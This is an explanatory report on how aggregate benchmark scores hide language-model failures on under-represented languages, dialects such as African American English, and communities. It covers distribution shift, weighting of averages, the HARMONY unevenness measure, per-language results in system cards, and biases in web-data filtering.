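# How Benchmarks Miss Language-Model Failures on Under-Represented Languages, Dialects and Communities

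## Benchmarks, populations and distribution shift

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to produce text by training on very large collections of it. A benchmark score measures a model's performance only on the questions in the set, but people usually read it as a measure of how well the model will serve whoever uses it. That reading is mistaken when the set contains little or nothing from some of those users, such as speakers of languages with little text online, speakers of dialects that schools do not teach, and communities whose laws and customs seldom appear in writing.

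For example, in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same arithmetic problem in Standard American English and in African American English (AAE), a variety that many African Americans speak. The problem asks how many more movies than books there are in a school series with 8 different books and 10 different movies. It also mentions 19 books read and 61 movies watched, which are irrelevant to the answer, 2. The AAE version opens "Say we got 8 different books and 10 different movies". GPT-4o ignored the irrelevant numbers in the Standard American English version but not in the AAE version, which it answered incorrectly.

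The benchmark that supplied the problem has only the Standard English wording, which the model answers correctly, so its score doesn't reveal the failure on the AAE wording. The researchers found the failure because they had hired AAE speakers to rewrite about 1,200 benchmark questions. The resulting test, ReDial, has each question in both varieties, with the same correct answer.

A single item is weak evidence, because almost any change of wording can flip a model's answer, and newer models may well solve this sum in either form. But the same pattern appears across many questions. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used software to rewrite the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with AAE grammar. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, then missed 7.7% of the questions it had answered correctly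 in Standard English. Its accuracy over all the questions fell by only 2.3 percentage points, so some answers must have changed from wrong to right. The 7.7% figure exaggerates the damage because it leaves out these gains, but the net change doesn't show how many individual answers depended on the dialect.

### From items to a score

Evaluators call a single question or task in a benchmark an item, and how they score it depends on its format. In a multiple-choice item, the model picks one of several options and a program compares the choice with an answer key. For maths problems, Lin and colleagues told the models to put the final answer between two markers so that a program could find and check it. For programming problems, they ran the model's code against a set of tests and counted it as correct only if it passed every test.

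Open-ended items, which allow many acceptable answers, need a rubric (written criteria for each level of quality) and a grader to apply it. The grader is often a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, recommends checking automatic grades against human judgements on a representative sample.

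Pass-or-fail grading records the same zero whether the model lacks the fact, misreads the question, refuses to answer, or gives the right answer in a form the grading program cannot read.

The aggregate score is one number that summarises a model's results over the whole benchmark, and usually it is the share of items passed. If the benchmark has $n$ items, and $s_i$ is 1 when the model passes item $i$ and 0 when it fails, then

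$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i .$$

Mean accuracy counts every item equally, so a group (people or inputs that share a language, dialect, community or context) affects the score only in proportion to the number of items it supplies, and a group that supplies none has no effect. NAAIMES accepts mean accuracy for headline comparisons but calls it insufficient on its own, and tells evaluators to keep the full record of inputs and outputs.

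NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards agency, distinguishes two things $A$ could measure. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is performance across the larger set of similar questions, and it carries more uncertainty because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. Evaluators who want to make broader claims about a model usually need generalized accuracy.

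The conclusion then depends on what counts as "similar". A model's results on a thousand maths problems in Standard English are good evidence of how it will do on more of them. They may or may not be evidence of how it will do on the same problems in AAE, and no calculation on those results can settle which. The error bars around a score cover only the chance variation from sampling the kinds of question in the benchmark, not the difference between those and other kinds. The evaluator has to compare the benchmark with the target population, which is the people and uses that the conclusion is meant to cover.

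### Distribution shift

Statisticians use the term distribution shift for a difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. When the training inputs differ from those in use, the model tends to fail because it has had little relevant data to learn from. If the test inputs also differ from those in use, the benchmark misses these failures. This combination is the worst case for users, and it is common because a language with little text online leaves model builders little to train on and benchmark authors little to borrow.

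In symbols, let $x$ be an input and $y$ its correct answer. The distribution of the pair splits into two factors,

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x),$$

where $P(x)$ gives how often each input occurs and $P(y \mid x)$ gives which answer is correct for it. Either factor can change.

Covariate shift is a change in $P(x)$ that leaves the right answers unchanged. In the school-series problem, for example, the wording changes but the answer is still 2. A change of script can also cause covariate shift. Many people in India type their languages in Latin letters. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of what models do badly because it is rare in their training text, cites work in which models performed consistently worse on such messages than on the same languages in their own scripts, even where the models appeared to have inferred what the user meant.

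Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model, and gives a rough gauge of how far the text lies from the model's training text. On ReDial, Lin and colleagues found that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B had an average perplexity of 9.4 on the Standard versions and 17.5 on the AAE versions.

Covariate shift can also occur in a test that seems to cover a group, if the test's text differs from the language the group uses. A model's score on synthetic African American English (AAE), for example, is weaker evidence of how it handles real AAE. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) point out that most evaluations of bias against such varieties have used synthetic, stylised or decontextualised text. They instead sampled 100 stretches of real AAE conversation, which they considered closer to what a chatbot would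 receive.

Subpopulation shift keeps the same groups and changes their proportions. Suppose a benchmark for a banking assistant has nine English questions for every Swahili one, and the bank then launches the assistant in a Tanzanian town where the ratio runs the other way. Nothing about English or Swahili has changed. If $\pi_g$ is the share of group $g$, the inputs follow

$$P(x) = \sum_g \pi_g\,P(x \mid g),$$

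and only the shares $\pi_g$ differ between test and use. Formally this is a change in the inputs as well, so the category overlaps with covariate shift. It deserves a name of its own because it is easier to handle: an evaluator who has a separate score for each group can recombine the scores in the new proportions.

In concept shift, $P(y \mid x)$ changes, so the same input has a different right answer. The answer to "How old do I have to be to buy beer?" is 21 in the United States and 18 in the United Kingdom. Answers to questions about tipping or what to bring to a funeral also depend on custom. Grammar can also change the right answer. In AAE, "He don't take no breaks" means that he takes none, but a reader who lets the two negatives cancel concludes that he does take breaks.

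Whether a shift counts as concept shift or covariate shift depends on how much context the user includes. Most people asking a legal question don't say where they are because they take it for granted, so the same question can have different right answers, which is concept shift. If the user adds "in Scotland", the right answer no longer varies, and the remaining problem is covariate shift, because questions about Scots law are scarce in the training text.

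Parallel tests, the kind that exposed the school-series error, also miss concept shift because they deliberately use the same answer key in every language. If an American question about the drinking age is carefully translated into Swahili, the correct answer on the key is still the American one. A model that gives that answer to a user in Dar es Salaam is marked correct, even though Tanzania's drinking age is different.

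### Rare groups and absent groups

A benchmark can under-represent a group by including few items for it or none, and the two cases require different work. If 12 of a benchmark's 1,000 items are in Yoruba, an evaluator can compute a Yoruba score from them, but it will be a poor estimate. Standard ways to improve it include writing more items, weighting the existing ones properly, and using data from related groups.

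If a benchmark has no Yoruba items, weighting its results cannot produce a Yoruba score. Someone has to write new items, or predict the score from results in other languages and defend the assumption that the model performs similarly on Yoruba. Lin and colleagues hired writers because the benchmarks they started from had no AAE items.

Most of the world's languages are missing from general-purpose multilingual benchmarks. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, an index of the resources available for 8,168 languages, checked nine multilingual benchmarks and found 210 of those languages in at least one. They argue that nobody can verify a claim that a model supports a language outside the benchmarks. That is slightly too strong, because the count leaves out tests built for a single language family, and some of the other 7,958 languages will have one. The argument does hold for anyone who relies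 on the general-purpose benchmarks.

### Languages, dialects and "low-resource"

A dialect is a variety of a language spoken in a particular region or by a particular social group, with its own regular patterns of grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. The standard variety, such as Standard American English, is the one taught in schools and used in official writing. Its status comes from institutions, and linguistically it is one of several varieties with equally strict rules.

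African American English (AAE) has around 33 million speakers, according to Lin and colleagues, more than many national languages have. Researchers also call it African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or African American Language, terms with somewhat different connotations. In AAE, the *be* in "He be working" marks a habit, so the sentence does not mean that he is working now. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) warn that a model may accept such a sentence as valid but explain it as a relaxed version of Standard English, missing the grammatical distinction.

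The line between a dialect and a separate language depends partly on politics and partly on how languages are catalogued, and the cataloguing affects evaluation. Massoud and Ahmadi give Malay a score of 24 out of 100 for available resources, although their source lists roughly 250 million speakers. Indonesian, which belongs to the same continuum of varieties, ranks eleventh in the world. This is largely because researchers file most data from the continuum under the code for Indonesian.

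Malay also shows why the number of speakers is a poor guide to which languages the field calls low-resource. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 papers, found little consensus on the term's meaning and several interacting criteria. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) proposes replacing the single label with 11 dimensions. In *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!*, Hämäläinen (2021) complained that papers had applied the label to work on Chinese, Arabic and Bengali as well as Finnish. Five years later, Massoud and Ahmadi counted 1,073 languages that had been given this label or a similar one, with speaker populations ranging from a few hundred to more than a billion.

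A workable definition of a low-resource language is one with little digital text or little labelled data (examples to which people have attached the correct answer), however many people speak it. Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World*, open with two official national languages, one with 29 million native speakers and the other with 18 million. The first has about 2 million Wikipedia articles, more than 360 times as many as the second, which has 5,500. Small languages can also have more resources than their number of speakers would suggest, as Basque and Welsh do, where institutions and speakers have worked to create them. Across all the languages with usable figures, Massoud and Ahmadi report only a moderate rank correlation, 0.46, between numbers of speakers and resources.

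Many later studies group their results by the resource classes of Joshi and colleagues. They sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes, from 0 to 5, based on the labelled datasets in two large catalogues and the unlabelled text on Wikipedia. Class 5 has seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese. The 2,191 languages in class 0, including Warlpiri, have about a billion speakers in total and almost no labelled or unlabelled data.

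### Rare regions, rare failures and silent failures

A rare region is a kind of input that is sparse or absent in the training data, the test data or both, such as maths problems in AAE or questions about the by-laws of a small town. Models may fail very often on these inputs. A rare failure, by contrast, is an unlikely error on ordinary inputs, such as getting a simple sum wrong once in a thousand attempts.

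An aggregate score does not show whether errors are spread across all users or concentrated in one group. Two assistants might each fail on one request in a thousand. The first makes its errors at random across all its users. The second fails only on requests in a particular dialect, which make up one request in 500, and it fails on half of those, so speakers of that dialect have an assistant that works half the time. Testing more ordinary requests, or running the same ones repeatedly, will reveal the first assistant's errors. For the second, a thousand ordinary requests would include only about two in the dialect, so the evaluator would do better to collect requests in that dialect.

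NIST reports that a group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of problems, one about reading small tables and the other about spotting invalid logical arguments, but that their failures were distributed differently. On the table problems, the models were more consistent across attempts at the same question and their performance differed more between questions, so failures were concentrated on particular items. On the logic problems, more of the variation came from models answering the same question differently on different attempts.

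A silent failure is one that neither the reported score nor the model's answer reveals. When a model refuses or replies in the wrong language, the user at least knows to look elsewhere. But according to Badhe and colleagues, models asked about rare or thinly documented topics often produce fluent, false statements with no sign of uncertainty. In their clearest example, law, models may do well on standard bar-exam questions and still invent material when asked about local statutes, the procedural rules of lower courts or seldom-cited cases. The exam result looks reassuring, the false answer reads like a correct one, and the person asking often can't check it.

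## How an average score hides a failing group

Sorting a benchmark's items by group turns its aggregate score into a weighted average. If group $g$ supplies a share $w_g$ of the items, and the model answers a share $a_g$ of that group's items correctly, then

$$A = \sum_g w_g\,a_g , \qquad \sum_g w_g = 1 .$$

This equals the share of items passed, but writing it by group shows how much each group can affect it. If one group's accuracy changes by $\Delta a_g$ and the others stay the same, the aggregate changes by $w_g\,\Delta a_g$, so even a very large change has little effect on the aggregate when $w_g$ is small.

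Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 10 of them in Yoruba, and a model gets 90% right in every language. A new version still gets 90% of the other 990 items right, but only 4 of the 10 Yoruba ones. Yoruba accuracy has fallen by 50 points, while the aggregate has fallen from 90.0% to 89.5%. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation from drawing one set of questions rather than another, is about 0.95 points for these 1,000 items. A developer would reasonably attribute the half-point drop to noise, and five more correct answers among the other 990 items would cancel it.

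A larger benchmark solves only part of the problem. With 100,000 items in the same proportions, the standard error shrinks to about 0.1 points, so the half-point fall becomes visible. But the aggregate still doesn't show whether the fall came from Yoruba or was spread across all the languages, in which case it would hardly matter.

The formula also gives a limit on how badly a group can be doing. The other groups can score at most 100%, so

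$$a_g \ge \frac{A-(1-w_g)}{w_g} .$$

If a group has 1% of the items, the right-hand side is zero or negative whenever the aggregate score is 99% or lower. A model can therefore score 98% on a benchmark where 1% of the items are in Yoruba and still get every Yoruba item wrong.

### Micro and macro averages

Evaluators call the ordinary mean over items the micro-average. For the macro-average, they compute a score for each of the $G$ groups and then give every group the same weight:

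$$M = \frac{1}{G}\sum_g a_g .$$

If the Yoruba items form one group and all other items form another, the macro-average falls from 90% to 65% in the new version, a drop that is easy to notice. With more groups, a failure in one of them lowers the macro-average less. Across 42 languages, a 50-point drop in one language lowers it by only 1.2 points.

The macro-average is also noisier, because a group with 10 items counts as much as a group with 990. One lucky guess in Yoruba raises the two-group macro-average by 5 points but the micro-average by only 0.1. The macro-average also depends on how the evaluator defines the groups. Counting Malay and Indonesian as two languages gives their shared continuum twice the weight it would have as one, even though the model's answers are the same.

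Neither average describes a particular set of users. To describe one, the evaluator has to replace $w_g$ with $\pi_g$, the group's share of the target population. Suppose the bank in the earlier example is choosing between two models. Model P gets 95% of English items and 60% of Swahili items right, while model Q gets 90% of English items and 85% of Swahili items right.

| Weighting | Swahili share | Model P | Model Q |
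|---|---|---|---|
| By item, as in the benchmark (micro) | 10% | 91.5% | 89.5% |
| Equal for each language (macro) | 50% | 77.5% | 87.5% |
| By use in the Tanzanian town | 90% | 63.5% | 85.5% |

Model P scores higher than the other model on the benchmark but 22 points lower in the town. The ranking reverses when Swahili makes up one sixth of the items. Neither model's answers change, so the mix of languages determines which model wins.

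### HARMONY, a measure of unevenness

An evaluator could publish a second number beside the average to warn readers when results are uneven. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) proposes one called HARMONY, which measures how evenly a model's performance is spread across a benchmark's subdomains.

Most benchmarks lack a useful list of subdomains, so the method derives one from the model's own predictions. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). For each item, the method averages these probabilities over the positions in the correct answer. Two items count as similar if their averaged distributions have a low symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. A clustering algorithm then sorts the items into 2 to 20 subdomains, using the number that gives the most compact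 and best-separated clusters. Each model gets its own subdomains, because items with similar predictions under one model may have different predictions under another.

Let subdomain $i$ hold a share $w_i$ of the items, with accuracy $a_i$. The calculation first scores how close each subdomain lies to the aggregate $A$:

$$K_i = \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{a_i-A}{b}\right)^2\right).$$

The bandwidth $b$ sets how quickly this closeness falls away. It is 1.4826 times the median distance of the subdomain accuracies from their own median, or 0.02 if that is larger. Multiplying closeness by size and rescaling gives each subdomain a share $p_i$ of the total, and HARMONY is the normalised entropy of those shares over the $k$ subdomains:

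$$p_i = \frac{w_iK_i}{\sum_j w_jK_j}, \qquad H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_i p_i\log p_i .$$

$H$ is 1 when all subdomains have equal shares and close to 0 when one subdomain has nearly the whole total. A low value can mean that the model's ability is uneven or that one subdomain supplies most of the items.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues checked the clustering with a set of questions they built on biology, history, economics and popular culture. Each question had true paraphrases and decoys that shared its wording but had a different answer. Their similarity measure matched 77.7% of the paraphrases and 2.1% of the decoys to the original question, while a common method that compares sentence meanings matched 54.1% of the paraphrases and 21.1% of the decoys.

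They then computed HARMONY for 36 openly available models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and found that it varied widely between benchmarks. To see whether these differences mattered, they rebalanced each benchmark by deleting items that closely resembled others. Accuracy barely changed on benchmarks with high HARMONY, such as the yes-or-no question set BoolQ, but changed by statistically significant amounts on those with low HARMONY, such as PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research questions. The design explains some of this contrast, since they deleted up to half the items from the benchmarks with the lowest HARMONY and as little as 5% from those with the highest. The changes still show that some published averages depend heavily on how many near-duplicates a benchmark contains.

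Average scores also hid changes during training. In two OLMo 2 models, HARMONY dipped early and then rose steadily as the models were trained on more text, while accuracy rose only slightly. HARMONY fell with model size in the Qwen and Llama families but rose in Gemma and OLMo, so larger models did not reliably perform more evenly.

As an alarm for one failing group, however, HARMONY is weak. Suppose a benchmark has ten subdomains of equal size, and a model scores 90% on nine and 40% on the tenth. The aggregate is 85%. Most of the subdomains are tied, so the bandwidth takes its minimum value of 0.02. The nine good subdomains lie 5 points from the aggregate and get a closeness of about 0.002. The failing one lies 45 points away and gets practically zero. After rescaling, each of the nine has one ninth of the total, and

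$$H = \frac{\log 9}{\log 10} \approx 0.95 ,$$

compared with 1.0 for a model that does equally well everywhere.

The depth of the failure makes almost no difference. If the tenth subdomain is at 80% instead of 40%, the formula still gives 0.95, because that subdomain drops out of the calculation either way. A model that scores 40% on nine subdomains and 90% on one also gets 0.95. A model that scores 90% on five subdomains and 40% on the other five gets a perfect 1.0, because all ten are equally far from the aggregate. Real scores would give less regular results, but in each of these simplified examples, a reader who took a high HARMONY value as proof that no group was failing would be wrong. The variance of the group scores, or just the lowest score, would reveal the problem in the last example.

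HARMONY can also miss a failing group because its clusters follow the model's predictions, not the people who write the questions. Maths problems in AAE may land in the same cluster as other maths problems and be averaged with them. An evaluator can avoid this by using languages or dialects as the subdomains, since the formula needs only a size and a score for each. But no choice of subdomains can reveal failures on a group that has no items. Uzunoğlu and colleagues say that a high value does not rule out narrow coverage, and they present the measure as an addition to subdomain scores.

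### What developers report by language

When companies release a new model, they usually publish a system card, which describes how they tested it. Many readers will have no other source of information about how well the model performs in their language.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) breaks down scores by language in unusual detail. The company measured the gap between English and several low-resource languages, which it had not done in earlier cards. It tested its own and two competitors' models on Global MMLU, a version of the MMLU exam in 42 languages. The table below gives the percentage of correct answers for each tier of languages and for two individual languages.

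| Languages | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.1 | 92.9 | 93.9 | 93.1 | 94.4 |
| 15 high-resource | 91.1 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.5 | 92.9 |
| 14 mid-resource | 90.0 | 90.2 | 91.6 | 90.9 | 92.5 |
| 12 low-resource | 81.3 | 83.8 | 85.5 | 87.2 | 89.4 |
| Igbo | 77.9 | 76.7 | 80.8 | 85.3 | 88.1 |
| Yoruba | 73.2 | 80.3 | 81.3 | 82.4 | 86.2 |
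| All 42 | 87.9 | 88.7 | 90.1 | 90.1 | 91.8 |

Sonnet 4.6's overall score of 88.7% is about 4 points below its English score, but its Igbo score is 16.2 points below. The drop from English is very small in French and Hindi and large in a few African languages. Someone who saw only the average would guess that the model does slightly worse outside English.

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Pro tie at 90.1% overall, but Opus leads by 0.7 points on both the high-resource and the mid-resource languages, and GPT leads by 1.7 on the low-resource ones. The tie depends on 12 of the 42 languages being low-resource. If the benchmark had half as many low-resource languages and the average in each tier stayed the same, Opus would lead by 0.3 points. With twice as many, GPT would lead by about 0.4. Developers often advertise margins this small.

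The average also obscures what changed between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. The overall score rose by 0.8 points, nearly all of it from low-resource languages, with Yoruba alone gaining 7.1. English fell by 0.2 and Igbo by 1.2. The newer version may therefore be slightly worse for Igbo speakers despite its higher average, although the results have no error bars and a change that small could be chance. On MMMLU, the multilingual exam that supplies the single figure in the card's summary table, the new model scored 89.3% and the old one 89.5%, so a customer who relied on the summary would have concluded that nothing had improved.

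These comparisons are less exact than the decimals suggest, partly because the models ran with different settings for how much they could reason before answering. Sonnet 4.6 scored about 7 points higher at maximum effort than with reasoning turned off. Anthropic also excluded the small fraction of responses that its software could not read, and did not report that fraction for each language. If a model produces more unreadable output in Igbo than in French, excluding it inflates the Igbo score.

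Even the full table doesn't show how scores vary by dialect. Its one row for English covers only the standard variety used in MMLU, so an AAE speaker can learn little from the 92.9% score. The same applies to the dialects of every other language in the test.

By September the reporting had become much less detailed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes Global MMLU as covering languages from French and German to Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, but gives only one score per model: 94.0% for Fable 5.1, 93.6% for its predecessor Fable 5, 92.5% for Opus 5 and 89.0% for Sonnet 5, all from a single trial. On MILU, an exam in ten Indian languages and English, Fable 5.1 averaged 93.0% over five trials. Anthropic acknowledges, when describing the model's training, that output quality varies by language, but it reports multilingual results only as averages.

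A model could average 94.0% over 42 languages by scoring 95% on 41 of them and 53% on the other, or 96.3% on 41 and zero on the other. These scores are hypothetical, and 53% would be surprising for Fable 5.1, given that the weakest language for Opus 4.6 in February was Igbo, at 80.8%. More likely, several languages remain 5 or 10 points behind English, but the average can neither confirm nor exclude that.

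The improvement over Fable 5 is equally ambiguous. A rise of 0.4 points could mean that every language gained 0.4, or that 41 gained 0.9 and one lost 20. In February Anthropic said that it was researching ways to improve Claude in low-resource languages. Readers could have judged the results of that work from a second table like the first, but they cannot judge them from the September average. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company released an upgraded version of the model on November 9.

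### When an average is enough

Averages remain in use because a table of 42 scores is hard to use. Someone choosing between two models, each better in some languages, has to weigh the languages against each other, and an agreed average weighs them the same way for everyone. It also limits selective reporting, because a developer with 42 results and no fixed summary can advertise only the languages in which its model scores well.

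The average is less noisy, too. Suppose an evaluator asks 100 separate questions in each of 42 languages, and the model's true accuracy is 90% in all of them. Each language's score has a standard error of 3 points, while the average of all 42 has one of about 0.5. (For translations of the same 100 questions the average improves less, because a question that is hard in one language tends to be hard in the others.)

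This noise produces false alarms when people search through the individual scores. In the same example, about two of the 42 languages would differ significantly from 90% at the usual 5% threshold, although nothing is wrong with any of them. The lowest score would typically be about 7 points too low. An evaluator who reports the worst language without allowing for this will nearly always seem to find a failing group, whether or not one exists.

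In the Sonnet 4.6 card, Igbo, Yoruba and Chichewa are the three lowest-scoring of the 12 low-resource languages for all five models, which come from three different companies. Chance cannot explain this, because noise would change the bottom three from model to model. Faulty translations could still be part of the cause, since every model was tested on the same ones. The pattern shows that something is wrong for those languages, but not whether the fault lies in the models or the test.

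How far to trust an average therefore depends on the decision. If one model leads in every group, it ranks first under any set of weights, as Gemini 3 Pro does in the February table, where it has the highest score of the five models in every row. If the group scores are close together, the average is a fair description of each group. If the weights match the target population, the average is a good estimate of how often the model will be right across all its users.

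That estimate can be accurate and still conceal a failing group. If 1% of a bank's customers write in Yoruba, the correct weight for Yoruba is 1%, and a 50-point shortfall in Yoruba lowers the correctly weighted average by half a point, just as it did in the benchmark. The bank can use the average to choose a supplier, but it needs a separate Yoruba score to find out whether its Yoruba-speaking customers can use the product. When a developer has already tested 42 languages, publishing the separate scores takes almost no extra work, because it needed each language's result to calculate the average.

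## Which languages and communities are missing from training data and tests

Separate scores for each language help only people whose language has been tested. Most languages never are, for reasons that start with how training data is collected. Developers train language models mainly on text from the web. To be included, a community's language has to be written down and posted online, recognised by software that sorts pages by language, and kept by filters that discard poor-quality pages. Some text is lost at each step, and benchmark authors then tend to choose from what is left.

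### From speech to web text

Many people speak one language at home and write in another, usually the one they learned at school. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) cites a UNESCO estimate that 40% of the world's population has no access to education in a language they speak or understand. People who never learned to write their first language put little of it online.

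According to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026), English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, although fewer than one person in five speaks it. Languages of low- and middle-income countries are under-represented even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026), in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, write that English supplies a disproportionate share of the high-quality text used to train the leading models.

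The shortage is severe in Africa, which has over 2,000 languages and nearly a fifth of the world's people. In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, a study from the African research network Masakhane, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) counted 341 active language editions of Wikipedia in June 2025. Of these, 53 were in African languages, and together they had less than 5% of the articles. The team also examined FineWeb2, a dataset for training language models that Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) built from about 5 billion web documents in over 1,000 languages other than English. African languages make up less than 0.5% of its documents, while Russian alone makes up 13.3%.

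The number of speakers explains only part of this unevenness. Occhini and colleagues counted the models for each language on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. Among languages with at least one model, speaker numbers explained about 30% of the variation in the number of models (on logarithmic scales). Nigerian Pidgin had 10 models for about 85 million speakers, and Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, had as many models as Igbo, with 31 million. These counts measure developers' effort and are weak evidence of how well the models work. Developers have mostly worked on languages with official status or other institutional backing. One exception is Klingon, a language invented for *Star Trek*. Microsoft released a translation system for it in May 2013, when Somali and Igbo still had none.

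### Losses in language identification

Web pages seldom carry reliable language labels, so developers run identification software that assigns each document a language and a confidence score. Penedo and colleagues explain that if the software has no label for a language, text in that language is either removed or labeled as another language. They used GlotLID, which has 1,880 labels, while builders of earlier collections used identifiers with as few as 107.

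A language identifier can have a label for a language and still fail to recognize text written in it. In *CommonLID* (2026), Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues asked speakers of 109 language varieties to mark which parts of real web pages were in their language, then tested eight identifiers on the marked text. They measured performance by F1 score, which is high only when an identifier finds most of a language's text and seldom applies the label to anything else. GlotLID scored 96.5 on FLORES+, a set of clean, professionally translated sentences, and 68.6 on the web text. The two tests cover different languages, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but all eight identifiers scored lower on the web text.

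One reason training data lacks everyday text in many small languages is that language identifiers, the programs that sort web text by language, are trained on only religious text in those languages, mostly the Bible. An identifier may therefore fail to recognise the same language in a forum post, and a model trained on the text it selects inherits this bias. In 70% of FineWeb2's 1,868 sub-collections, each of which holds one language in one script, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia.

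When language identifiers make mistakes, they usually mistake a language for one with more resources, according to *ConLID* (2025). The paper tested a new identifier on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the identifier mistook Chimborazo Highland Quichua, spoken in Ecuador, for 15 different languages.

Language identifiers can also fill a small language's collection with pages in the wrong language. Suppose a web crawl contains 10 million pages in a large language and 1,000 in a small relative of it. An identifier recognises all 1,000 small-language pages and mislabels 0.1% of the large-language pages as the small language. That adds 10,000 wrong pages, so 91% of the small-language collection is in the large language. On a test with 1,000 pages of each, the same identifier would make one mistake. Penedo and colleagues report that false positives sometimes exceed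 90% in real collections of this kind.

Developers can raise the confidence score that a page needs to be kept, but this also discards genuine text. For Swahili, Penedo and colleagues got the best model with a low threshold of about 0.3, and even that removed almost 65% of the documents labelled Swahili. An earlier collection, mC4, used a threshold of 0.7 for every language.

For some small languages, Penedo and colleagues also removed documents that contained none of the language's distinctive words. This rule was too strict for English-based pidgins, which share much of their vocabulary with English, so the team kept documents whose web addresses pointed to the right language. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used software to delete stray English lines from their data, but had to exempt Nigerian Pidgin because the software deleted too much genuine text in that language.

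### Losses in quality filtering

Text in African American English (AAE) can still be left out of training data after a language identifier labels it English. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues used a classifier to search for AAE in 12 mainly English training collections. In most of them, the classifier identified between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents as AAE. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages, the share was 0.0009%.

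These estimates are rough because the classifier was trained on tweets. Three AAE speakers checked a sample of the documents it had flagged in C4, a widely used training dataset, and found no AAE features in more than half. Many of these were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The true share may therefore be even lower, unless the classifier also missed a lot of AAE.

C4 exists in two versions, with and without a filter that deletes every page containing a word from a list of offensive terms. The filter reduced the whole collection by about 8%, from 395 million documents to 365 million, but it reduced the number of documents flagged as African American English (AAE) by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604. Deas and colleagues then tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to remove AAE than mainstream English.

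Switching off the filters would not add much ordinary AAE to training data, however. Most of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of AAE conversation than tweets or song lyrics, but few such transcripts are online. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters. The annotators judged that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found AAE features were probably not written by native speakers. Some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media.

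### How benchmark authors choose languages

Benchmark authors, like model developers, need existing text and software to find it. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues could not ask volunteers to search the whole web for pages in their languages, so they used existing language-identification software to select the pages. Some volunteers had almost nothing to annotate because the software had found too few pages in their language.

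Researchers who translate an existing test don't have to find text in each language, but they still have to choose which languages to include. Other researchers have built tests of topic classification and reading comprehension from FLORES-200, a set of sentences translated into about 200 languages, so any language left out of FLORES-200 is also missing from those tests.

The influence is clear in how Azime and colleagues sort African languages by their readiness for inclusion in AI safety benchmarks:

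| Readiness level | Number of languages | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully ready | 15 | Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo |
| Mostly ready | 10 | Xhosa, Tswana, Twi |
| Emerging | 33 | Wolof, Tigrinya, Lingala |
| Foundational support needed | All others | Tigré, Wolaytta |

They ranked languages in the top three levels by the amount of text in FineWeb2, the quality of machine translation into the language, the number of speakers, and whether a country where people speak it has a national AI policy. But for these levels they considered only the 57 African languages in FLORES-200, plus Nigerian Pidgin, which they included because it has so many speakers and models can apply to it what they learn from related languages. They put every other language in the lowest level, even if it had a sizeable collection of text, because without a standard test nobody can compare how well models handle a language.

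Choosing languages this way is practical when a benchmark has to be built soon, but it is circular, because a language qualifies for a new test largely because an earlier test included it. More than 97% of Africa's languages are at the lowest level, and for most of them this means only that FLORES-200 left them out.

"Fully ready" means that researchers have enough material to test a language, but models may still handle it badly. Igbo, Yoruba and Chichewa (which the list calls Nyanja) are all at this top level, yet all five models in Anthropic's February results scored lowest in these three languages.

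### How sparse text leads to errors

During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token and adjusts its internal settings to reduce its average error. If pattern $f$ (a word, a construction or a fact) makes up a share $p(f)$ of the training text, and $\ell_f$ is the model's error on it, the average error is

$$L = \sum_f p(f)\,\ell_f .$$

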